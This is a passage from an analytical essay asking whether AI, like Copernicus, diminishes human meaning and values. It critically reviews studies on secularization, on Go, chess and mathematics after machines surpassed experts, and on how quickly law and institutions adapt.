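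The method's weak point is that it uses living people as records of the past. A woman born in 1915 was about 77 when she answered a survey in 1992. She had outlived many of her schoolmates and may have changed her mind about divorce. Ruck and colleagues checked whether each generation's religious answers shifted from one survey to the next and found no evidence of this in 91 per cent of countries. But the surveys cover only about 25 years, and the method works only if values stay fairly stable for much longer. They claim too much when they write that economic growth did not cause secularization in the past, although their results do count against the simplest version of Svozil's account.

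The results also give little support to the idea that scientific discoveries themselves cause secularization. Enrolment in higher education, where people are most likely to encounter modern science, predicted later economic growth but not later secularization. Ruck and colleagues accept that something else may have driven both religious and economic change. They doubt that it was technology, because technology should affect the economy before it affects religion. That order seems right for steam engines and electricity, but perhaps not for the contraceptive pill, which can change family life long before it changes a country's output.

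### Robots, programmers and belief in God

Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) that robots and AI weaken religion in a way that science has not. Their main explanation is that people often turn to God for practical help, for instance when they are ill or short of money, and may do so less once a machine can solve the problem.

The researchers first compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using the number of industrial robots in each and a poll that asked more than two million people whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. The share who said yes fell by about 3 per cent per decade in countries with many robots but hardly changed in countries with few. Wealth and population did not account for the difference, and the spread of mobile phones and electricity did not predict religious decline. The researchers found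 a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas.

It is hard to see how these robots could have done what the theory requires, because a robot that welds car doors in Nagoya does not help people with the things they pray for. Most people in Japan have never encountered one. Countries and cities with many robots also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The data on individuals are more useful.

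Jackson and colleagues followed tens of thousands of people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2020, and rated each person's exposure to AI by how important programming was in their occupation. People whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average had 45 per cent lower odds of believing in God. The association remained after the researchers controlled for income, age, gender, political conservatism and how much the job involved biology, chemistry, mathematics or medicine.

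People whose work involved more biology were somewhat less likely to believe in God, but work involving chemistry or mathematics made no clear difference. People whose work involved more medicine or dentistry were considerably more likely to believe. The theory doesn't easily explain this, since doctors have better tools than most people for solving the problems that others pray about. Perhaps watching patients die matters more than having the tools, or perhaps religious people are more drawn to medicine.

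The same kind of selection could explain much of the result for programmers. To get around this, the researchers followed 5,542 people who had answered at least six surveys, and checked whether each person's belief changed when their exposure did. They found a weak association, with an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 would mean no association. Programming is also a poor measure of exposure to AI in these years. Someone who built websites in 2009 probably used no AI, and might have lost their faith because of their colleagues.

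A smaller study measured AI use directly among 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer, most of them Muslims, over three weeks. Those who used AI more at work in the first week rated religion as less important and practised it less in the second, even after the researchers accounted for how religious each person had been at the start. Three weeks is a short time in which to lose faith, and people may instead have had less time for prayer during a busy week with the new system.

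The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,371 participants that compared AI with science as ideas. Half read about three advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and half about three scientific topics, such as photosynthesis. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each text strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The average rating was 0.71 points lower for AI than for science, and 1.05 points lower among religious participants.

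Jackson and colleagues describe this as evidence that learning about AI reduces religious conviction, but the experiment cannot show that. Nobody read a neutral text, so the whole difference might have come from people who felt closer to God after reading about photosynthesis, much as Swammerdam saw God's work in the anatomy of a louse. Participants also rated only how far a text strengthened their conviction, so disagreeing that an article about ChatGPT brought them closer to God doesn't mean that it took them further away.

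Participants associated laws of nature more with science than with AI, and in a statistical analysis this perception accounted for the whole difference in conviction. The researchers suggest that AI seems to give humans powers that people used to attribute to God. If so, AI might make people less religious without disenchanting them in Weber's sense, because they would be replacing one power they regard as outside nature with another. The evidence for this is weak, since participants may have thought of photosynthesis as natural and of ChatGPT as a product.

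### Meaning in rich and poor countries

The best-known evidence on how meaningful people find their lives comes from the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener. In 2014 they compared 132 countries using a Gallup poll in which people said whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. Religion accounted for part of the gap in meaning, even after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, fertility and individualism. Suicide rates were higher in rich countries, and a country's level of meaning predicted them better than its level of satisfaction did.

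The Global Flourishing Study, a later survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, similarly reported in 2025 that many economically developed countries did comparatively badly on meaning and purpose.

This is the most encouraging evidence available for the view that the loss was real and lasting. Educated Europeans of 1500 lived in poor and religious societies, and if they resembled people in such societies today, most of them would have said that their lives had meaning. But the evidence concerns wealth and religion, not astronomy. It is also compatible with Svozil's claim that very few people would go back, since someone may reasonably prefer a long and comfortable life to one that feels more meaningful.

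National averages can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues warn that an association between groups may disappear or even reverse among individuals. For example, religious people in a rich country might find their lives no more meaningful than atheists there do, and both might differ from people in a poor country for some other reason, such as how close they live to relatives. Many poor countries also record suicides badly. A person who answers yes to a single question about purpose may mean that God has a plan for her, or only that her children need her.

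If people get much of their sense of meaning from religion, discoveries could reduce it by making them less religious. Arold found no clear sign that lessons on evolution made people less religious. Discoveries could also directly reduce the sense of meaning of people who were never religious, as Nietzsche thought they had. Arold did not ask about this, though the question would have been easy to add.

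### What would settle it

Only the first link, from discovery to belief, has good causal support, since Arold shows that people who learn about a discovery at school often still believe it as adults. The link from belief to values is the weakest. The lessons on evolution led a few more people to work in the life sciences but had no clear effect on religion or political attitudes. The arguments about free will weakened belief in free will, but there is little evidence that they changed behaviour. People in more religious countries tend to report a greater sense of meaning, but this doesn't show that people who lose their religion will lose their sense of meaning. Tools may affect religion more than ideas do, though the evidence for this comes mostly from studies of robots and programmers.

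A larger version of Arold's study could settle much of this question. To detect a fall in religiosity of about 3 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 36,000 people, twenty times his sample, and probably more because students in the same state resemble each other. They would also need to ask about meaning and about moral questions that don't divide Republicans from Democrats, such as what people owe to animals.

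Separating the effects of learning about AI from the effects of using it requires an experiment. Suppose an education ministry randomly assigned its school districts to four groups. Students in the first group would have lessons on what AI can do and how it works, those in the second would get an AI assistant for their schoolwork, those in the third would get both, and those in the fourth would get neither. Researchers would then question the students every few years until they were about thirty. Psychologists have already had people read a short text about AI and then asked them what makes humans special, but they cannot tell from a single reading whether a change lasts.

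If the lessons alone changed what students valued, AI would be affecting them as Copernicus is supposed to have affected Europeans. If only the assistant changed their values, chloroform would be a better comparison. The ministry would have trouble keeping the fourth group away from chatbots. No such trial could show what happens when a whole society changes at once, because then even people who never use AI have priests, employers and children who do.

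## What happens to people when machines outdo them

Some groups of experts, though far smaller than a whole society, have already discovered together that a machine is better at their work. Chess players discovered this in 1997, professional Go players within a week in March 2016, and many mathematicians in 2026. They had spent years developing these skills, so if being outdone by machines takes meaning from people, they should be among the first to feel it.

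### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory, has far more possible positions than chess. Many experts had expected that computers would need another ten years to beat the best players. Lee Sedol of South Korea had won eighteen international titles when he played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, and lost four. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

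Lee has also said that he learned Go as a work of art that two people make together, and that since AlphaGo it has felt more like checking an answer sheet. This is a different loss from losing the chance to be the best in the world. Only a handful of players ever had that chance, but a change in the character of the game could spoil Go for any player.

Lee's retirement is weaker evidence than it seems. He had left the professional players' association in 2016 after a dispute, and by 2019 he was older than most champions. Most of his colleagues kept playing. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo before Lee's match. He then worked with DeepMind and said the program had made him a better player. When AlphaGo played a move against Lee that it calculated a human would have chosen about one time in ten thousand, Fan called it beautiful.

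The programs also freed players from some of their teachers' rules. Teachers had long told beginners not to invade a corner at the start of a game, because the opponent gains too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded corners early, and strong professionals soon did the same.

Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured this change in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move they used a program much stronger than any human to estimate two probabilities:

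loss from a move = chance of winning after the program's choice − chance of winning after the player's choice

A smaller loss meant a better decision. To make these comparisons, the program examined 58 billion positions that could have arisen but didn't. The researchers also recorded when a player made a move that nobody in the earlier records had made in the same sequence of play.

The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. New moves became more common and now tended to accompany better decisions. In a separate study of professional games, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that young players improved more than older ones. This fits Harvey Lederman's expectation that the loss will fall mainly on people who are already adults when the change comes.

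The results don't show that players became more inventive, because a move that is new to humans may have come from a program. Playing a memorized, unusual opening would raise both measures. The results do show that superhuman programs didn't make professionals give up or play carelessly. Players stopped deferring to some inherited rules, which is a kind of freedom, though many now defer to the program instead.

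### Why chess survived

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The defeat evidently didn't stop people from wanting to play, since Chess.com announced in 2025 that it had 200 million registered members. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes chess as thriving and draws on its example to argue that mathematicians should not expect to keep AI out of their field altogether.

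Chess players keep machines out of the contest itself. They study with programs at home, but everyone agrees that they should play without them. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis in a toilet with a phone during a tournament, and the international federation took away his title. This kind of cheating is a real drawback of strong programs, because a player who loses to a brilliant move may now wonder whether a program found it.

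Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, shows what happens when a federation allows computer help. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, because players with good programs rarely make mistakes that their opponents can exploit. A few enthusiasts still enjoy it, but almost nobody watches.

The ban doesn't deprive anyone outside the game of anything they need. Spectators want to see a person win under pressure, and a stronger machine can't give them that. But a patient who needs a new antibiotic wants the antibiotic, so requiring chemists to find it unaided would be cruel. Windows on Theory argues similarly that recreational and competitive mathematicians can set their own standards, but that anyone who cares about applications can't refuse discoveries people made with AI.

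### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust than chess players. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The company released more than 700 further solutions in October. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that humans and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

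After the September announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem because anybody needed him to, and that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk Ken Ono gave at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, warned an audience of about 150 students and academics that their profession might not exist when the students graduated. They were so angry that he couldn't get through a slide without interruption.

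Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked more systematically how young mathematicians felt. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, collected 268 responses between 17 September and 8 October. About 85 per cent came from graduate students and the rest from postdoctoral researchers, at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these percentages from the survey:

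| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Chance of a permanent-track job | 76% harder to get | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people answered "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

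These figures probably exaggerate how distressed young mathematicians are in general, because people who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the form. The students sent it to colleagues, who forwarded it to their departments, and it also spread through conference chat groups. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before the October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

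The question about staying in mathematics also records only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 per cent would have given the same answer as one who had decided to leave. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, but only 8 per cent had decided to. The researchers would have to contact the same people in a few years to find out how many had left.

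### Losing a job and losing a reason

A young mathematician may want to leave the field because she expects to find no job or because she no longer sees the point of the work. Only the second reason is a loss of meaning of the kind Nietzsche or Weber described. The two reasons are hard to separate in the survey. One respondent compared what an administrator might pay for a professor's computing, $2,000, with the $40,000 a year a postdoctoral researcher would cost. Someone who fears this comparison may still love mathematics as much as ever.

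One of the survey's questions comes close to separating these motives. It asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task were "proof digestion", explaining computer-checked proofs until the community understands them deeply. Mathematicians would still have work, but they would no longer make the discoveries. More than half said they would rather leave, according to DeepTech. The separation isn't complete, because some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for such work.

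The answer is odd because DeepTech also reports that respondents ranked deep understanding and beauty ahead of solving problems among their favourite aspects of mathematics. Machines that supply proofs to study ought to suit people with these preferences. One respondent explained why such machines may not, writing that reading an AI's proof is like crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the walker has never touched the rock walls of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be built there.

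If that is right, these mathematicians want an understanding they can get only by struggling with a problem themselves. Lederman values discoveries for results such as understanding, and so could accept their complaint without conceding that it matters who was first. Once a machine has proved a theorem, a student can still spend a month on it, but the month is harder to justify to a supervisor, and the student will know that the answer is a few minutes away. One respondent admitted to skipping the struggle of reading difficult arguments and said that it became harder to go back each time.

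Other respondents felt no such loss. One was relaxed about AI because they had never been motivated by pushing the frontier forward: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it inconsistent to say that mathematics is beautiful in itself and then quit because a machine does it better. This is a fair criticism of someone who claims to care only about the beauty of theorems, but not of someone who loved discovering them, just as a keen cook can stop enjoying dinner parties if the food arrives ready made, however good it is. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written answers, so we can't tell from them how common either attitude is.

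The survey also shows a loss of openness. One research group said it had presented unfinished work to a visiting student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. The group had agreed to solve the problem with little help from AI. Other respondents said they now avoided discussing their ideas or listing open problems at the end of a paper. They can still think what they like, but they feel less free to say it, even though no church or government has forbidden them to.

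### Proofs that nobody understands

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, gave a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon perform a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and then to ask why they do mathematics. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on the lecture, takes the same approach.

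The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarizes how Tao divided problem solving into stages. Somebody has to find a proof, check it and explain it. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and want to use it, and it may eventually enter the textbooks, where engineers and physicists look for it. AI systems are good at finding and checking proofs, but Tao worried about proofs of 100,000 lines that even the people who asked for them don't understand. He said mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone to show the value of their work, which worked until somebody "figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

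Tao's list suggests plenty of work for people, but it doesn't show that machines will be bad at the later stages. A program that explains its own proofs well could take over much of the explaining. His more lasting point is that mathematicians should decide where to use AI in their work, instead of leaving that to outsiders. This is a claim about what mathematicians value, and it would hold even if machines could write excellent textbooks. It also goes further than *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, in which Tao and Tanya Klowden asked people to stop arguing about whose intelligence is at the centre. People could adopt that attitude and still have no say in how their profession changes.

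The New York mathematician Alexander Gamburd thinks the danger extends far beyond mathematics. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) argues that mathematics gave Enlightenment thinkers their proof that people can have knowledge without authority. Readers of Euclid, whatever their social rank, don't have to trust him, because they can follow each step until they see that the theorem must be true. Gamburd distinguishes such a demonstration from a certificate, which makes a statement certain without showing why it is true. For three centuries, with a few disputed exceptions, mathematicians could get certainty only through demonstration.

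Gamburd doesn't object to mathematicians using computers. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the strategy and could explain it. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with AI and Alpöge on the fluid equations, explained their main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour. Gamburd worries about proofs so long and strange that no human could understand them in a lifetime. He expects AI systems to produce such proofs because companies train them to pass a proof checker, and this training doesn't reward clarity.

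Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certainly true and people believe it on authority without being able to understand it. Medieval theologians held some truths about God in this way. He thinks the real turning point will come when mathematicians accept such a statement and build on it. In what he calls a Middle Ages in reverse, mathematics will then have articles of faith, and the people who can question the machine will be its clergy.

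This argument is about freedom as well as meaning. Galileo argued that it is useless to order an astronomer to disbelieve a proof, which depended on someone having followed the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Alpöge released it, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

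But Gamburd exaggerates when he compares a certified theorem to a command from a sovereign. Anyone can run Lean's checker, and members of the Lean community compiled and checked the proof independently of Anthropic. A medieval villager had no such way to test what his priest told him about the Trinity. Within days, mathematicians at several universities also began writing a version of the proof for human readers, so people may eventually understand it. Gamburd's argument is strongest for a proof that nobody could ever translate in this way. He predicts such proofs but gives no example from 2026.

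The loss would also affect some people more than others. Most people already believe Fermat's Last Theorem because experts told them it is true, so an unreadable proof would make little difference to them. It would matter much more to mathematicians, who chose their profession partly because nobody in it has to take anyone's word for a result.

### Mathematicians who gained

The American mathematician Matt Baker has used AI to prove new theorems and, more importantly to him, to understand ideas that interest him. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool and writes that he would be thrilled if he could freeze the present moment. He thinks the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, and that AI already helps with that.

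Baker also says he is angry and in mourning. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that when she reads a paper, she marvels at the human brains behind it and feels part of a conversation that has lasted thousands of years. AI-generated mathematics does not give her the same awe. She said she would not buy an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band. Baker replied that his focus on the good side might be a coping mechanism. He has both gained and lost from AI, so a survey that forced him to choose between "positive" and "negative" would miss most of what he thinks.

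His position makes the gain easier to enjoy. He says AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and he worries most about graduate students. Yet some graduate students gain too. Vasiliy Neckrasov of Brandeis University used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they contained anything he needed. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he says AI now directs him to the right passages, and he reads them feeling "more focused, more motivated". In the survey, another young researcher found unsolved problems less daunting because AI always offered a place to start. But this person had also missed some obvious observations, because it is hard to look for more ideas after AI has supplied five.

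In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to adapt to AI by giving up their "ownership culture", in which a person's standing depends on proving things first. They want departments to judge people by talks, discussion and teaching as well as papers. This would be a value change in the full sense, because mathematicians would admire different people. It might be an improvement, since a generous teacher who publishes little currently gets less credit than she deserves. But the change would come from committees rewriting their rules, which they could have done before AI existed.

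### Time saved and creativity displaced

In other sciences most people still use AI as an assistant. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and an MIT research group. The scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. A biologist can now think of experiments faster than she can grow the cells for them. About 41 per cent of the scientists had a longer list of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 per cent had a shorter one.

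These scientists gained time, a real freedom, but the figures don't show whether they found their work more meaningful. The seven hours are also their own estimate, and two of the three organizations behind the survey sell or develop AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a much-discussed 2024 paper that seemed to offer better evidence, is not reliable. It reported that materials scientists became more productive with AI and that 82 per cent of them became less satisfied with their work, a figure people still repeat. In 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a student, said that it had no confidence in the data.

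Individual scientists may also gain while science as a whole becomes narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined some 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but together they covered a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. The narrowing contrasts with Go, where players tried more new moves. A Go player can try any opening freely, whereas scientists using AI have a reason to choose subjects with plenty of data.

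The philosopher Eamon Duede worries about a subtler displacement. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) distinguishes creative products from creative approaches. A theorem may be new and valuable even if someone found it mechanically. An approach counts as disciplinary creativity only if it is creative, addresses a problem that experts in the field value, and applies the field's knowledge and methods. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem meets all three conditions.

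Duede then compares two uses of computers. Appel and Haken used the tools of their field to reduce the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations. Their computer then extended the mathematicians' creativity by checking the list, which people could have done by hand given enough time.

His other case concerns cap sets, a simple form of which appears in the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features. For eight features, the largest one they knew of had 496 cards.

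In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere found a cap set of 512 cards. They gave a language model a short program with a gap and asked it to fill the gap with a rule for choosing which cards to add first. Another program ran each rule, checked that the result was a cap set and scored it by size. The researchers then gave the model some of the best rules to improve on, and repeated this about a million times. They had trained the model on computer code but not specially on mathematics, and could use the same method on quite different problems.

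Duede concludes that this approach may be creative but isn't creative mathematics. Because people did not solve the problem with mathematical expertise, the success displaced that expertise. He thinks such methods could let people solve far more problems while reducing the value of pursuing science.

The cap-set case supports Duede less well than he suggests, because the method produced readable programs. When the researchers read one it had written for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry they had not known about and used it to get a better result, so they were still applying their expertise after the machine had finished. The case is also no longer typical. OpenAI's agents attacked the Navier–Stokes problem by building on years of pencil-and-paper work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By Duede's definition, the discipline's expertise was central to that proof, but machines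 were applying it instead of mathematicians. This change seems closer to what upsets Lee Sedol and the young mathematicians, since few of them would feel better if they heard that the machine had used their own methods.

### When nobody has to keep a place for people

Chess and Go players kept their profession because part of what they sell is that a human is playing. Research and most other paid work don't have this protection. A university could decide to employ mathematicians because it values human understanding, but it would have to keep paying for this every year, and someone could always propose a cheaper alternative. So the history of chess supports the prediction that people will continue to enjoy mathematics, but gives much less reason to expect that anyone will pay them to do it.

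The experts in these cases are also unusual. Most had been the cleverest child in their school and had competed for years for a few positions. A bus driver or a nurse may never have based her self-worth on being better than everyone else, and might feel little when a machine surpasses her. But she may have fewer savings and less choice of other work than Lee Sedol, who was rich and famous when he stopped, or a disappointed mathematician, who can still apply for a job at a bank.

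That last comfort depends on machines overtaking only some professions. If they overtook nearly all of them at once, few people would have another career to move to. But people might mind less, because much of the pain of failure comes from comparison with luckier friends, and their friends would be in the same position. None of the existing cases can show which effect would be stronger.

The nearest historical example of a community without work is discouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They walked more slowly and lost track of how they spent the day. But they were poor and had hoped to return to work, so the study can't show what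 would happen to people who had plenty of money and knew they weren't expected to work.

### What people call human

Most people will hear about AI in the news, much as most Europeans heard about Copernicus, and will never have a machine take their championship title or prove a theorem they were working on. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) tested whether such news changes people's idea of what it is to be human.

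Researchers first asked people which traits humans share with AI and which are distinctively human. The traits people thought were shared included using logic, remembering things and recognizing faces. Those they thought distinctive included having a sense of humour, being moral and loving someone. Some participants then read about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. All rated how essential each trait is to being human, and those who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings.

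Young-Jae Cha and colleagues had reported a similar response in South Korea in 2020, a few years after Lee's defeat. People there who felt that machines threatened human distinctiveness put more weight on qualities machines seemed to lack. This was a related experiment, not a replication, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

Both results fit the history of chess, which people stopped treating as a good measure of intelligence once computers learned to play it. They also suggest that a decentering need not leave people feeling worthless, because they can come to place more value on something the machine can't do. They may be deceiving themselves when they do this, or they may have overrated logic before and be correcting the mistake.

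The experiments show less about whether people's values change, because someone can believe that humour is essential to being human without valuing it more, hiring funnier people or spending more time with friends. The participants also answered within minutes of reading, so nobody knows whether they still thought the same a month later. A study linking news about AI to what parents encourage in their children would be a much better test, since it would record what people do over years.

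People who turn to valuing traits that set humans apart from machines may also have to choose different traits later. Chatbots already write jokes, and some users believe that a chatbot loves them. But a woman who simply cares most about her own children can continue to do so when the next model comes out.

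## Who would hold the new freedoms, and how fast

People can change what they admire without permission, but they can't safely publish a forbidden book or practise a minority religion until a court, church or government stops punishing them for it. Even when a discovery removes a fear, discredits an authority, undermines a prohibition or supplies a new tool, someone in office usually still has to act before people can use the new freedom openly.

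### From 1543 to 1822

The first laws on religious toleration came within decades of Copernicus's book but were not a result of it. In January 1573, while the throne was vacant and the next king unknown, Polish nobles promised to keep the peace among themselves whatever their religion. Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 to end a civil war between Catholics and Protestants, and his grandson Louis XIV revoked it in 1685.

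England's Toleration Act followed in 1689, two years after Newton's *Principia*. It let Protestants worship outside the Church of England, but it excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity. Newton secretly denied the Trinity, so the law did not protect his beliefs. Parliament did not extend toleration to people who shared that view until 1813. In 1695, Parliament let the law requiring a licence for every printed book lapse, mostly because of complaints about the printers' monopoly. In 1697, the authorities in Edinburgh hanged a student named Thomas Aikenhead for blasphemy.

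The Catholic Church took even longer to accept the new astronomy. In 1728 the English astronomer James Bradley showed that the Earth's motion causes a small yearly shift in the positions of the stars. Thirty years later the Congregation of the Index, the office that listed forbidden books, dropped its general ban on books that taught this motion as fact, but books by Copernicus and Galileo stayed on the list. In 1820 Filippo Anfossi, the chief censor in Rome, still refused to license a textbook by Giuseppe Settele. Settele appealed to the Pope. The Inquisition ruled in his favour, and in September 1822 it told censors to stop refusing books that taught the Earth's motion. The 1835 edition of the list left out Copernicus and Galileo.

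Most readers had a shorter wait. A Leiden printer published Galileo's last book in 1638, while Galileo was still under house arrest, and Catholic astronomers could discuss the moving Earth if they called it a hypothesis. Freedom of conduct often took longer. English women could not become lawyers until 1919, 246 years after Poullain argued that the mind has no sex. Attempted suicide remained a crime in England until 1961, 184 years after Hume's essay defending suicide was published.

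### A century in a decade

AI might shorten these delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it could produce a century's worth of progress in ten years or less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends meant that the amount of work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year (2.5 × 10). Once AI systems can do what researchers do, total research effort should start to grow at roughly this rate.

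Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which over ten years is an increase of almost ten million times, about a thousand times the growth required.

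They expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers don't need slow experiments, and the proofs of 2026 fit this expectation. But their list of the last century's developments also includes feminism, decolonisation and the spread of human rights. Research effort explains these much less well, since a country can have many more political philosophers without extending the vote to anyone. The calculation therefore gives much stronger support for expecting a century of mathematical progress in a decade than for expecting gains in freedom to speed up as much.

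MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote that a century may be an understatement and that a millennium of ideas might be a better comparison. The table shows how long the delays after Copernicus would last at each pace if everything did speed up together.

| Event | Years after 1543 | A century in a decade | A millennium in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church suspends Copernicus's book (1616) | 73 | 7.3 years | 0.7 years |
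| Inquisition convicts Galileo (1633) | 90 | 9.0 years | 0.9 years |
| English Toleration Act (1689) | 146 | 14.6 years | 1.5 years |
| General ban on Copernican books ends (1758) | 215 | 21.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Rome tells censors to license such books (1822) | 279 | 27.9 years | 2.8 years |

At the slower of these two rates, someone who read the book at 20 would be 48 when Rome accepted it. This would remove one difficulty in deciding whether the freedom was worth the loss, because the people who lost the old picture of the world would live to enjoy what they got in return. But if only research sped up, and the Church still took 279 years, researchers would make nearly 2,800 years' worth of discoveries before the Church accepted the first one.

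### Whether law and morals would keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second case is closer to the truth, since nobody knows how to make people think or negotiate ten times faster. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only a day to decide, the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course.

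Procedures also take time, but making courts and parliaments faster could make people less free. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires fifteen days' notice. Such rules annoy people in an emergency, but they give opponents a chance to object. The Parlement of Paris saved many people accused of witchcraft by keeping to a procedure that local judges found too slow.

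Recent history is more encouraging about how fast institutions can move. Surgeons first transplanted a human heart in December 1967, and by August 1968 a committee at Harvard had proposed a definition of death based on the brain. Doctors needed a definition, and few people had an interest in preventing one. Moral opinion has sometimes changed quickly too. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. But many people changed their minds after a friend or relative came out to them, and it is hard to see how a machine could make that happen in two and a half years.

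AI could also make people less willing to listen to new ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that heliocentrism, evolution and atheism disrupted the social order, and predicts that AI will uncover equally radical truths. Its main concern is that people will ignore them. Someone who knows that software can argue persuasively for anything may decide to distrust every surprising argument. The Inquisition had years to consider Galileo's claims, whereas a legislator might receive a hundred machine-written treatises in a week, with no easy way to tell which are sound.

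### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. His examples were the aeroplane, which can be used to bomb people; the wireless, which can be used to spread propaganda; and the contraceptive, which lets people now alive decide who will be born. Surgeons who sterilized people under eugenic laws also had this kind of power.

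Lewis then imagined a generation that had learned to shape human nature, with the work controlled by a few people he called the conditioners. The result would be the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men", most of them not yet born. Later generations would have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided what those generations would want to do with them.

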